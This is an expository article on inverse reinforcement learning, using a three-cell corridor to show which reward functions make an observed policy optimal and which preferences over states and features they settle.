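# Inferring an agent's preferences over states from its optimal policy in small environments

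## Agents, policies and rewards in a small environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, wants from how it behaves. IRL searches for a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the most basic form of the problem, which *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out, the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy, meaning its complete rule for acting. The observer assumes that this policy is the best one for the agent and asks which reward function would make it so.

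An agent's policy is usually optimal for many reward functions, so the natural answer is a set of them. Most of the difficulty is in working out what the functions in that set have in common.

### Where the question comes from

Economists were the first to ask how to infer preferences from choices. In a 1938 article, Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, the idea that a consumer's choices show what the consumer prefers. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from those choices whether a change in prices had left someone better off, and he worked out when this is possible. Purchases are fairly easy to interpret because buyers get what they pick. The preferences of an agent that acts over many steps are harder to infer, since it may pass through a state it dislikes to reach one it likes.

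Control engineers encountered the harder case in the 1960s. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) studied one form of it in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. A year later, Rudolf Kalman posed the problem that engineers now call inverse optimal control, which is to find every performance measure under which a given rule for steering a system is the best possible. Kalman solved it for a restricted class, linear systems with a single control and a quadratic penalty.

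Econometricians study this question in a field called dynamic discrete choice. John Rust extended models of one-off choices to sequences of choices in 1987. Researchers in the field try to infer people's preferences and beliefs from what they do over time, often to predict behaviour in untried conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Danish car taxes, which had been so high for so long that past data could hardly show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same owners would behave under other rates.

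Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the problem into machine learning with *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then characterised all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), Russell was motivated partly by the difficulty of writing models of human and animal behaviour by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers better to new environments than a policy does. A slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, but the reward function still applies and the agent can use it to plan again.

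The two fields developed separately for a long time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that econometricians and machine learning researchers had arrived at the same probabilistic model of noisy choices under different names. Meanwhile, applications have grown large. Arora and Doshi describe how IRL extracted a reward function over 24 features (measurable properties of a situation) from an expert pilot's flying, and a helicopter used that function to learn advanced manoeuvres. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips.

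Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They want to know what a system is pursuing, and its behaviour is often their main evidence. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, write that understanding an agent's goals from its behaviour is fundamental to alignment. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies IRL to language models, on the grounds that the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, leaves the reward functions behind a model's behaviour implicit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI might take in changed circumstances when its past behaviour fits more than one model of its world.

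None of these cases provides a complete policy that is guaranteed to be optimal. Elhadad and colleagues start from the concern that real agents depart from the optimal behaviour that goal-recognition methods usually assume. The idealised problem is still the place to begin, because it isolates one source of uncertainty, the inference from behaviour to reward.

### States, actions, policies and values

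The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions available in each state. Transition probabilities, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that the agent lands in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls an MDP without its reward function an *environment*.

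The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t in the total, so with γ = 0.9, a reward one step away keeps 90% of its weight and a reward ten steps away keeps about 35%. Economists usually write the discount factor as β.

A deterministic policy π assigns one action to each state. The value of a state s under that policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on:

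V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum. Everything after the first term is just the value of the next state, discounted once, which gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summing over all next states s′

The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state. This gives a linear system with one equation and one unknown per state, and Rawat and Rust note that it always has exactly one solution.

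An optimal policy earns at least as much expected discounted reward as any other policy, from every state. Its values satisfy a second Bellman equation, in which the agent picks the best action instead of following a fixed rule:

V\*(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

When two actions tie for the highest value, the agent may take either or choose randomly between them. Without ties, the optimal policy is deterministic, so a list of deterministic policies is enough for most purposes.

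The equation can also be used to test whether a policy is optimal. We compute the policy's values, then check in each state whether the agent would gain by taking a different action once and returning to the policy afterwards. If no such change helps in any state, the policy is optimal. In 1960, Ronald Howard built an algorithm on this test, called policy iteration, which keeps making the changes that help until none are left.

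### The three-cell corridor

The environment has three cells in a row, A, B and C. At each step the agent can stay or move to an adjacent cell, and every move succeeds. It has two actions in A (stay, right), three in B (left, stay, right) and two in C (left, stay), so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 deterministic policies. The observed policy is to go right in A, go right in B and stay in C. The observer knows the layout and the discount factor, γ = 0.9, but not the rewards.

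Let the agent receive a for each step it spends in A, b for each step in B and c for each step in C, whatever it does next. This is a state-only reward. Arora and Doshi list two alternatives, rewards that depend on the state and action together and rewards that depend on the whole transition, including the next state. A state-only reward for the corridor has three unknown numbers, while a reward on state-action pairs has seven, one for each action in each cell. A reward on state-action pairs also allows explanations that have nothing to do with the cells. For example, the agent might be indifferent between A, B and C but dislike stepping left. The observed policy would then also be optimal, tied with every other policy that never steps left. A state-only reward rules out this explanation by assumption, so any conclusion about which cells the agent prefers depends partly on that assumption.

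In some work, such as the Alignment Forum post *A simple toy coherence theorem*, only the agent's state at a final time T has value. Suppose the corridor agent cares only about being in C after ten steps. It can get there from A in two steps, which leaves eight to spare, so walking straight to C is one of many optimal plans, and the best action in a cell can depend on how much time remains. Since this agent doesn't care which cells it passes through, its walk to the right is weaker evidence about how it values the middle of the corridor than the same walk by an agent rewarded at every step.

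With the state-only reward, the values of the observed policy take three lines. In C the agent stays for good, so V(C) = c + 0.9V(C), and hence 0.1V(C) = c. Working backwards from there:

V(C) = 10c

V(B) = b + 0.9 × 10c = b + 9c

V(A) = a + 0.9 × (b + 9c) = a + 0.9b + 8.1c

Each coefficient is the discounted number of steps the agent spends in that cell. Starting from A, the agent spends one step in A with a weight of 1, one in B with a weight of 0.9, and all later steps in C with a combined weight of 8.1. The coefficients add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for any starting cell and any policy.

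Value and reward are easy to confuse here. With rewards a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2, the observed policy is optimal and the values are V(A) = 17.2, V(B) = 18 and V(C) = 20. B has a higher value than A because it is one step closer to C, even though the agent gets more reward from being in A. Somebody who watches the agent leave A for B therefore learns something about the values, but not whether the agent likes B better than A.

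The corridor is small enough for a reader to check optimality by brute force. The table shows this check for the simplest reward that fits, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and groups policies with the same values.

| Action in A | Action in B | Action in C | Number of policies | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | stay | 1 (observed) | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| stay | right | stay | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
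| either | stay or left | stay | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| right | right | left | 1 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| stay | right | left | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| either | stay or left | left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No policy beats the observed one in any column. The policy in the second row does as well as the observed one from B and C but fails from A, which is enough to make it suboptimal.

Listing every policy quickly becomes impractical. A corridor of twenty cells with the same rules has about 1.5 billion deterministic policies. The one-change-at-a-time test scales much better (the three-cell corridor needs only four comparisons), but it requires the values, and Rawat and Rust say the computation needed to solve for them grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. They also point out that the number of states grows quickly, since an environment described by three continuous quantities, each divided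 into 100 steps, has a million states.

Another practical obstacle, besides size, is that a complete policy is usually infeasible to obtain, as Arora and Doshi observe. Their example is a car merging onto a busy freeway. Recordings of real merges exist, but they don't show what the driver would do in situations that never came up. An observer who infers the wrong preferences from such recordings can always suspect that the data lacked a situation that would have revealed the right ones.

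The corridor has only three states, A, B and C, and the observer already knows what the agent does in each. If two reward functions both make that behaviour optimal, watching the agent for longer will not distinguish them.

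## The set of reward functions that make a policy optimal

The one-change-at-a-time test checks whether a policy is optimal for a given reward function. The observer, who knows the policy but not the rewards, can use the same test by treating the rewards as unknowns. Each comparison between the observed action and an alternative then becomes an inequality, and the reward functions that satisfy every inequality form the feasible set.

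### Deriving the condition

Ng and Russell did this for state-only rewards in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their theorem covers a policy that takes the same action, a₁, in every state. It also applies when the agent's action varies by state, because the names of actions are arbitrary. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, points out that the observer can renumber the actions so that a₁ is whatever the agent does in each state. In the corridor, a₁ then means "right" in A and B and "stay" in C.

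Let R be the column of rewards, one per state, and V the column of values under the observed policy. P_a1 is a square matrix whose row for state s lists the chance of landing in each state after the agent takes a₁ in s, so every row adds up to 1. P_a is the same kind of matrix for some other action a. Multiplying either matrix by V gives, for each state, the average value of the next state.

In this notation the Bellman equation for the observed policy is V = R + γP_a1 V. Collecting the V terms gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column unchanged. Hence

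V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R

The inverse of I − γP_a1 exists when γ is below 1. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …. The first term represents the agent's current state, the second gives the probabilities of its state one step later, discounted by γ, and so on. The entry in row s and column s′ is therefore the expected discounted number of steps that an agent starting in s will spend in s′.

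Now let the agent deviate once. If it takes a in state s and then returns to the observed policy, it gets R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state under a. If it sticks to a₁, it gets R(s) plus γ times the average value of the next state under a₁. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a proof for a robotics course, R(s) occurs on both sides and cancels. So does γ, as long as it isn't zero. What remains is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, in every state and for every other action. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

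(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

The first bracket is the change in the agent's chances of landing in each state when it takes the observed action a₁ instead of a. The inverse converts rewards into values. Each row of their product lists how many extra discounted steps the agent spends in each state by choosing a₁ over a, with negative numbers where it spends fewer. The inequality requires the rewards for these extra steps to add up to at least zero.

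The condition, like the test it comes from, holds exactly when the policy is optimal. For a corridor of twenty cells, it consists of only 38 inequalities, two for each inner cell and one for each end.

### The corridor's two inequalities

For the three-cell corridor, the inverse matrix has the rows (1, 0.9, 8.1), (0, 1, 9) and (0, 0, 10). These are the coefficients of a, b and c in the values V(A), V(B) and V(C). Every move succeeds, so applying (P_a1 − P_a) subtracts one of these rows from another. For example, going right in A leads to B and staying keeps the agent in A, so the difference is (0, 1, 9) − (1, 0.9, 8.1) = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

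| Cell | Alternative to the observed action | Extra discounted steps in A, B, C | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −1, 0.1, 0.9 | a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c |
| B | stay | 0, −1, 1 | b ≤ c |
| B | left | −1, −0.9, 1.9 | a ≤ 1.9c − 0.9b |
| C | left | 0, −1, 1 | b ≤ c |

If the agent leaves A now instead of one step later, it spends one less step in A, a tenth of a step more in B, and nine tenths of a step more in C. Leaving is optimal if this change does not reduce its reward.

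Four comparisons yield only two separate restrictions. The inequality b ≤ c occurs twice, and the one for going left in B is redundant, because its coefficients are the sum of those for staying in A and staying in B. The feasible set for state-only rewards is therefore

c ≥ b and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c

The rewards a = 1, b = 0, c = 2 pass both tests, since 2 ≥ 0 and 1 ≤ 1.8. If c is lowered to 1, the rewards fail the second test, since 1 > 0.9. An agent with those rewards likes A as much as C, and it would stay in A to avoid the unrewarded step through B.

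### The shape of the set

The rewards that satisfy each inequality lie on one side of a plane through the origin. The feasible set is the region where all these half-spaces overlap. In the corridor, with a, b and c as the axes, there are two inequalities and the feasible set is a wedge.

The set of reward functions that make a policy optimal is a convex cone, which means that multiplying any member by a positive number or adding two members gives another member. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, prove that this set is also a closed convex cone when states and actions vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

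An optimal policy never determines the scale of the rewards, because the agent only compares total rewards. If the reward in C is 1,000 instead of 1 and the reward everywhere else is zero, every total grows by the same factor and the best policy remains the best. The observer therefore can't tell how strongly the agent wants to be in C, only how the reward there compares with the others.

The reward R = 0 belongs to the set for every policy, since each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions of this sort silly, but no observation of behaviour can exclude them. The same is true of every constant reward, such as a = b = c = 5. Each row of extra steps in the table adds up to zero because the agent spends a discounted total of 10 steps under every policy, so a constant reward gives every policy the same return.

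Komanduru and Honorio's classification of IRL problems includes a case that never arises, in which no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal. They treat each row of coefficients as a point and assign a problem to this case if no plane through the origin has all the points on one side. But the entries in each row always add up to zero, so all the points lie on the plane at right angles to the constant rewards, and this plane meets their requirement. In the real worst case, *only* constant rewards make the policy optimal.

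The constant rewards, a = b = c, form the edge of the corridor's wedge. The wedge has the same cross-section all along this edge, so the observer can subtract c from all three rewards without losing information and plot the set in two dimensions, using a − c and b − c. In this plot, the set is the region between two rays from the origin. One ray represents the reward that is −1 in A and 0 in the other two cells, which gives the agent a reason only to leave A. The other represents the reward a = 0.9, b = 0, c = 1, under which C is just attractive enough to justify crossing B. Every feasible reward is a constant plus non-negative multiples of these two rewards.

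The angle between the two faces of the wedge is about 115 degrees out of 360. So if we drew a, b and c independently from the same bell curve, the observed policy would be optimal about 32% of the time. Knowing the agent's complete behaviour therefore rules out roughly two thirds of the possibilities.

### Rewards on state-action pairs

The same argument works for the corridor's seven state-action rewards, and it leads to a formula that generates every member of the set.

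Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following the observed policy afterwards. This equals r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], where E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The policy is optimal when Q(s, a) equals V(s) for the action taken and is no greater than V(s) for any other. Let ζ(s, a) be the shortfall V(s) − Q(s, a). Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

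where ζ is zero for actions that the agent takes and zero or more for actions that it doesn't take. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, prove that a reward is feasible exactly when it has this form for some V and some ζ. V can be any list of numbers, one per state. Whatever V the observer picks, it turns out to be the value function of the observed policy under the resulting reward.

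The formula subtracts the next state's value, but a lemma in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) adds it. The lemma covers undiscounted tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and the paper's own definition of Q implies a minus sign there. Suppose the agent has two steps left in C and each gives a reward of 1. The value is 2 now and 1 after the next step, so the reward for the present step must be 2 − 1 = 1, whereas a plus sign would give 3.

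In the corridor the formula gives these seven rewards:

| Cell | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | right (observed) | V(A) − 0.9V(B) |
| B | right (observed) | V(B) − 0.9V(C) |
| C | stay (observed) | 0.1V(C) |
| A | stay | 0.1V(A) − ζ₁ |
| B | stay | 0.1V(B) − ζ₂ |
| B | left | V(B) − 0.9V(A) − ζ₃ |
| C | left | V(C) − 0.9V(B) − ζ₄ |

The three free values and four penalties make seven numbers, the same as the number of rewards. The set therefore has as many dimensions as the whole space of rewards, and is limited only by the requirement that the penalties can't be negative. The counts also match for any deterministic policy. With n states and k actions in each, there are n values and n(k − 1) penalties, for a total of nk, which is the number of rewards.

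The three observed actions can have any rewards. Given those rewards, the first three rows determine V, and the remaining rows set an upper bound, but no lower bound, on the reward of each of the four actions that the agent avoids. As Metelli and colleagues explain, seeing an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how much worse the others are.

Some reward functions in this set explain the policy in odd ways. Suppose the reward for going right is −2 in A and −3 in B, and the reward for staying in C is −5 at every step. Then V(A) = −45.2, V(B) = −48 and V(C) = −50, so the value falls as the agent moves right. The observed policy is still optimal if the reward is at most −4.52 for staying in A, −4.8 for staying in B, −7.32 for going left in B and −6.8 for going left in C. Under these rewards, the agent dislikes being in C but goes there because no alternative has a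 higher return.

State-only rewards are the special case in which all actions in a cell have the same reward. Setting the rewards equal within each cell gives ζ₁ = 0.9(V(B) − V(A)), ζ₂ = ζ₄ = 0.9(V(C) − V(B)) and ζ₃ = 0.9(V(C) − V(A)). The values now determine the penalties, which are non-negative exactly when V(A) ≤ V(B) ≤ V(C). In terms of a, b and c, these are the two inequalities from before. The miserable agent above can't occur in this smaller set because its values fall from left to right.

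Metelli and colleagues also note that the agent's choice of actions affects only the ζ part of the formula, and how the environment works affects only the V part, which is a case of potential shaping.

### Occupancy measures and the normal cone

The feasible set also has a geometric description, which uses a policy's occupancy measure instead of deviations. The occupancy measure lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A corridor agent that starts in A and follows the observed policy has an occupancy of 1 for going right in A, 0.9 for going right in B and 8.1 for staying in C. The other four entries are zero. Some researchers multiply the entries by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1 instead of 10.

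The agent's expected total reward is the occupancy of each state-action pair times its reward, added up over all pairs. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose seven coordinates are its occupancies, and each reward function as a direction. The optimal policies are the points furthest in that direction.

A list of seven numbers can be the occupancy of a policy only if no entry is negative and the total for each cell equals the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. The second condition holds because the agent can only leave a cell as often as it arrives there. Together, these conditions define a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the occupancies of deterministic policies. For an agent that starts in A, the twelve deterministic policies correspond to only five corners. The six that stay in A all share one corner, because an agent that stays in A never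 uses its rules for B and C.

The observed policy is optimal if its corner lies at least as far in the direction of the reward as the other four corners. With state-only rewards, staying in A has a return of 10a, and the observed policy has a return of a + 0.9b + 8.1c. The observed policy does at least as well as staying in A when 9a ≤ 0.9b + 8.1c, which simplifies to a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c. Moving to B and staying there has a return of a + 9b, and the observed policy does at least as well when b ≤ c. Policies that randomize need no separate check because their points lie between the corners.

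The normal cone at a point is the set of all directions in which that point is furthest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of rewards r for which r · (d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every possible occupancy d, where d_e is the observed occupancy. The normal cone is wide at a sharp corner and narrow in the middle of a flat face. A deterministic policy is compatible with so many rewards because its occupancy lies at a corner. If an optimal agent regularly takes two different actions in the same state, it must be indifferent between them, and each such tie sets to zero a penalty that could otherwise have varied.

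Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the normal cone in general. Without safety constraints or a bonus for randomness, the cone consists of all rewards of the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], minus any non-negative penalty on each state-action pair with zero occupancy. For a corridor agent that starts in A, this matches the explicit formula given earlier.

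The set can also be written as the constraints of a linear program, the standard problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. A reward r belongs to the set if there is a list of numbers v, one per state, with these two properties:

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state and action

average of v over the starting states = total reward of the observed policy

Any v with the first property is an upper bound on what a policy can earn from each state. The second property means that the observed policy reaches this bound from where it starts, so no other policy can do better. Conversely, if the policy is optimal, the optimal values have both properties. In linear programming, this is called strong duality.

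For a corridor agent that starts in A, the observer has to find three numbers that satisfy seven inequalities and one equation. Computers can solve such problems with thousands of unknowns. The program stays linear even if r is also unknown, so it can search the whole feasible set at once. Parr remarks that with only these constraints and no objective, the program is under-constrained, and R = 0 is a valid solution. Ng and Russell therefore added an objective that favours rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

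Other researchers add a normalisation. Kim and colleagues consider only non-negative rewards that add up to 1, which fixes the scale but still allows the constant reward, which is 1/7 for each pair in the corridor. Kamoutsi and colleagues instead require all the penalties to add up to 1, which excludes the constant reward because it has no penalties.

### Ties and unvisited states

The feasible set includes rewards under which the observed policy ties with other optimal policies. For example, with a = 0.9, b = 0 and c = 1, V(A) and V(B) are both 9, so an agent that stays in A forever does as well as one that walks to C. Under a constant reward, all twelve policies are optimal.

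An observer who assumes that the observed policy is the only optimal one can replace every ≥ with >. In the corridor this gives c > b and a < 0.1b + 0.9c, and in the explicit formula it makes all four penalties strictly positive. The change removes the faces of the wedge, including zero and all the other constant rewards, but rewards arbitrarily close to constant remain in the set. For example, a = 0, b = 0, c = 0.001 satisfies both strict inequalities. The assumption also goes beyond the evidence, because an agent with two equally good options still has to choose one, and its choice looks the same as a strict preference.

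Ng and Russell's condition requires the policy to be optimal from every state, so the observer must know what the agent would do even in states it never reaches. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that the policy earn as much reward as possible from where the agent starts. This makes the agent's behaviour in unvisited states irrelevant.

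The two definitions agree for a corridor agent that starts in A, since it passes through every cell. If it instead starts in C and stays there, the observer learns only that no trip out of C is better than staying. Moving to B and staying there is no better if b ≤ c, as before, and moving to A and staying there is no better if 0.9a + 0.1b ≤ c. When both conditions hold, no other trip is better either. The rewards a = 1.1, b = 0, c = 1 now fit, although A has a higher reward than C, because the gain doesn't make up for the unrewarded step through B. They don't fit the full policy, since an agent with those rewards would never leave A.

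The wedge widens from about 32% of all directions to about 35%. The increase is small because the agent would have to cross just one cell of the corridor to reach A. With state-action rewards, the extra freedom allows penalties on going right in A and in B. The full policy includes both actions, but an agent that starts in C never takes them, so its behaviour doesn't show that they are optimal.

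## Which preferences over states and features the set settles

Every reward function in the feasible set explains the agent's behaviour equally well, so the observer can attribute a preference to the agent only if it holds under all of them.

### Necessary and possible preferences

The terms "necessarily preferred" and "possibly preferred" come from multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people rank options that differ in several respects. A client can often rank a few familiar options, and many scoring rules will reproduce that ranking. Earlier methods used one or a few of these rules. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) objected that the choice of rule was either arbitrary or left to a client who would find it difficult, so they kept every rule compatible with the client's ranking. They call option x necessarily preferred to y if every compatible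 rule scores x at least as high as y, and possibly preferred if at least one does.

In IRL, the options are states and the compatible rules are the feasible reward functions. Greco and colleagues check whether x is necessarily preferred to y by finding the smallest value of x's score minus y's score across all compatible rules. The preference is necessary if this value isn't negative. The same linear program works for rewards, but because rewards can be scaled freely, the smallest difference is either zero or unbounded below.

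We can find the corridor's necessary preferences without a program. With rewards written in the order (A, B, C), every feasible reward is a constant plus non-negative multiples of (−1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 1), so a ranking holds throughout the set if it holds for these two. Both rank C at least as high as A and at least as high as B, so these are necessary preferences. Their rankings of A and B differ, as do those of less extreme feasible rewards such as (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1). If we draw rewards from the same bell curve as before and keep the feasible ones, A ranks above B in 48% of them.

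Constant rewards belong to every feasible set, so no necessary preference can be strict, and any state is possibly "at least as good" as any other. A possible preference for x over y is therefore informative only in its strict form, which requires a feasible reward that puts x above y. Some feasible rewards put A above B and others put B above A, but none puts A above C.

Necessary preferences are transitive, so if x necessarily ranks at least as high as y, and y necessarily ranks at least as high as z, then x necessarily ranks at least as high as z. Possible preferences need not be transitive, because each may depend on a different reward function. As the observer learns more, the feasible set shrinks, which can only add necessary preferences and remove possible ones.

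The set also limits how strong some preferences can be. The inequality a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c is the same as a − b ≤ 0.9(c − b). So if the agent prefers A to B, that preference is at most nine tenths as strong as its preference for C over B.

These results require rewards that depend only on the state. If rewards also depend on the action, the corridor has seven of them, and the feasible set allows either order for each of the 21 pairs. The only necessary preferences left are between whole courses of action, such as going right in A and continuing to C rather than waiting a step first.

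### Reward, value and visits

The agent's step from A to B depends on the values of the two cells, not just their rewards. An agent has a terminal preference for a state if it wants the state for its own sake, and an instrumental one if it wants what the state leads to. Reward measures only the terminal preference, while value combines both. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe the fundamental challenge of IRL as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states.

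The two rewards that disagree about A and B show the difference:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, first agent | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, first agent | 8.6 | 9 | 10 |
| Reward, second agent | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value, second agent | 8.55 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Discounted steps when starting in A, either agent | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The values rise from left to right for both agents, as they do for every feasible state-only reward. The observer therefore knows the full order of the values but only part of the order of the rewards.

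B lies on the only route to C, so the agent has an instrumental reason to enter B regardless of how it values B itself. If a = 0 and c = 1, the observed policy is optimal for any b from −9 to 1. The agent may strongly dislike B and still cross it, because it spends only one step there and then stays in C forever.

Counting visits doesn't show which cells an agent prefers. An agent that starts in A spends more discounted steps there than in B, but the same agent starting in B never visits A, so ranking the cells by visits would give opposite orders for the same preferences. Even a very long stay can be uninformative, because an agent in a cell with no exit stays there whatever it wants.

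### How patience changes the reading

The corridor's inequalities so far assume γ = 0.9. For any γ above zero, the agent should leave A if V(B) ≥ V(A), which works out as

a ≤ (1 − γ)b + γc

The other inequality, b ≤ c, is the same for every discount factor γ. The table shows how the conclusions change with γ. Its last two columns again use rewards drawn from the bell curve.

| γ | Condition for leaving A | Rewards that fit the policy | Share of these with A above B |
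|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | a ≤ b | 17% | 0% |
| 0.1 | a ≤ 0.9b + 0.1c | 18% | 8% |
| 0.5 | a ≤ 0.5b + 0.5c | 25% | 33% |
| 0.9 | a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c | 32% | 48% |
| 0.99 | a ≤ 0.01b + 0.99c | 33% | 50% |

A nearly myopic agent cares about little beyond the next step, so it moves from A to B only if B is at least as good as A. Its walk therefore shows the full order a ≤ b ≤ c. A patient agent will accept almost any value of b to reach C, so its walk shows little more than that C is best.

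The discount factor is rarely known, so *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) counts a reward as feasible if the policy is optimal under it for at least one discount factor. In the corridor, apart from some ties, this larger set consists of all rewards under which C is best. Both necessary preferences still hold, but the allowed values of γ now depend on the reward. For example, (0.5, 0, 1) fits only if γ is at least 0.5.

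Xu and colleagues also prove a bound that explains why IRL can work better with a discount factor below the true one when data are scarce. A smaller γ allows fewer distinct optimal policies, so the learner is less likely to overfit. They measure success by how well the learned policy performs, but a discount factor that is good for imitation can be bad for inferring preferences. Suppose an agent with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) and γ = 0.9 walks right, and the observer assumes γ = 0.1. The observer will predict the walk perfectly but rule out the true rewards, since 0.5 is more than 0.1, and will probably conclude that the agent likes B better than A.

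Watching agents with the same tastes but different patience can settle more. Suppose an impatient agent stays in A while a patient one walks to C, and both go right from B and stay in C. Write γ₁ for the impatient agent's discount factor and γ₂ for the patient one's. Then

b + γ₁(c − b) ≤ a ≤ b + γ₂(c − b)

Since c ≥ b, the left side is at least b, so A ranks at least as high as B. The observer can conclude this without knowing either discount factor.

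Cao and colleagues prove a much stronger result for soft-optimal agents, which maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. The observer can work out how much better one action is than another from how often the agent takes each, which gives equations instead of inequalities. If two of these agents share a reward function but have different discount factors, both known to the observer, their policies usually determine that function up to a constant, unless actions have too little effect on what happens next.

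When the discount factors are unknown, two agents may not be enough. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried discount factors for soft-optimal agents in steps of 0.01 and checked whether any reward function fitted. With two agents in a small test environment, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fitted, and about 40% of these reward functions generalised badly to new tasks. With three agents, in this and two other environments, only the true discount factors worked. Each extra agent adds an equation for every state and action, but only one unknown per state and one unknown discount factor, so as agents are added, wrong discount factors soon fail to fit the data.

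For exactly optimal agents, Yao and colleagues used a different method, which recovered the order of the discount factors but not their sizes. The corridor shows why this can happen. If c > b, the inequalities above imply γ₁ ≤ γ₂ but don't determine the value of either one.

### From states to features

In an environment with thousands of states, a list of preferences between individual states would be little use. Researchers usually describe each state by a few features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where the features might record whether the car has just collided with another or is in the middle lane. The weights describe how the driver trades off these features.

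The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists the expected discounted amount of each feature that the agent encounters. These amounts are the expected feature counts. Let μ(s, a) be the counts after taking action a in state s and then following the observed policy. The policy is optimal if, in every state and for every alternative action b,

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0, where a is the observed action

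These constraints are linear in w, just as the earlier ones were linear in R.

Suppose that C is the only green cell in the corridor. Feature 1 is 1 in green cells and 0 elsewhere. Feature 2 measures how far right a cell is, with 0 in A, 0.5 in B and 1 in C. Going right in A instead of staying for a step trades a step in A for 0.1 in B and 0.9 in C, a gain of 0.9 of feature 1 and 0.95 of feature 2. In B, going right instead of staying replaces a step in B with a step in C, for a gain of 1 and 0.5. The weights must satisfy

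0.9w₁ + 0.95w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≥ 0

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Rewards in A, B, C | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0, 0, 1 | green |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0.5, 1 | to be far right |
| (1, −0.9) | 0, −0.45, 0.1 | green, but dislikes being far right |
| (−0.4, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.6 | to be far right, but dislikes green |

All four fit the agent's behaviour. The observer can't determine the sign of either weight, only that at least one is positive unless both are zero. Green and the far right are in the same place, so the observer can tell that the agent accepts the combination, but not which part attracts it.

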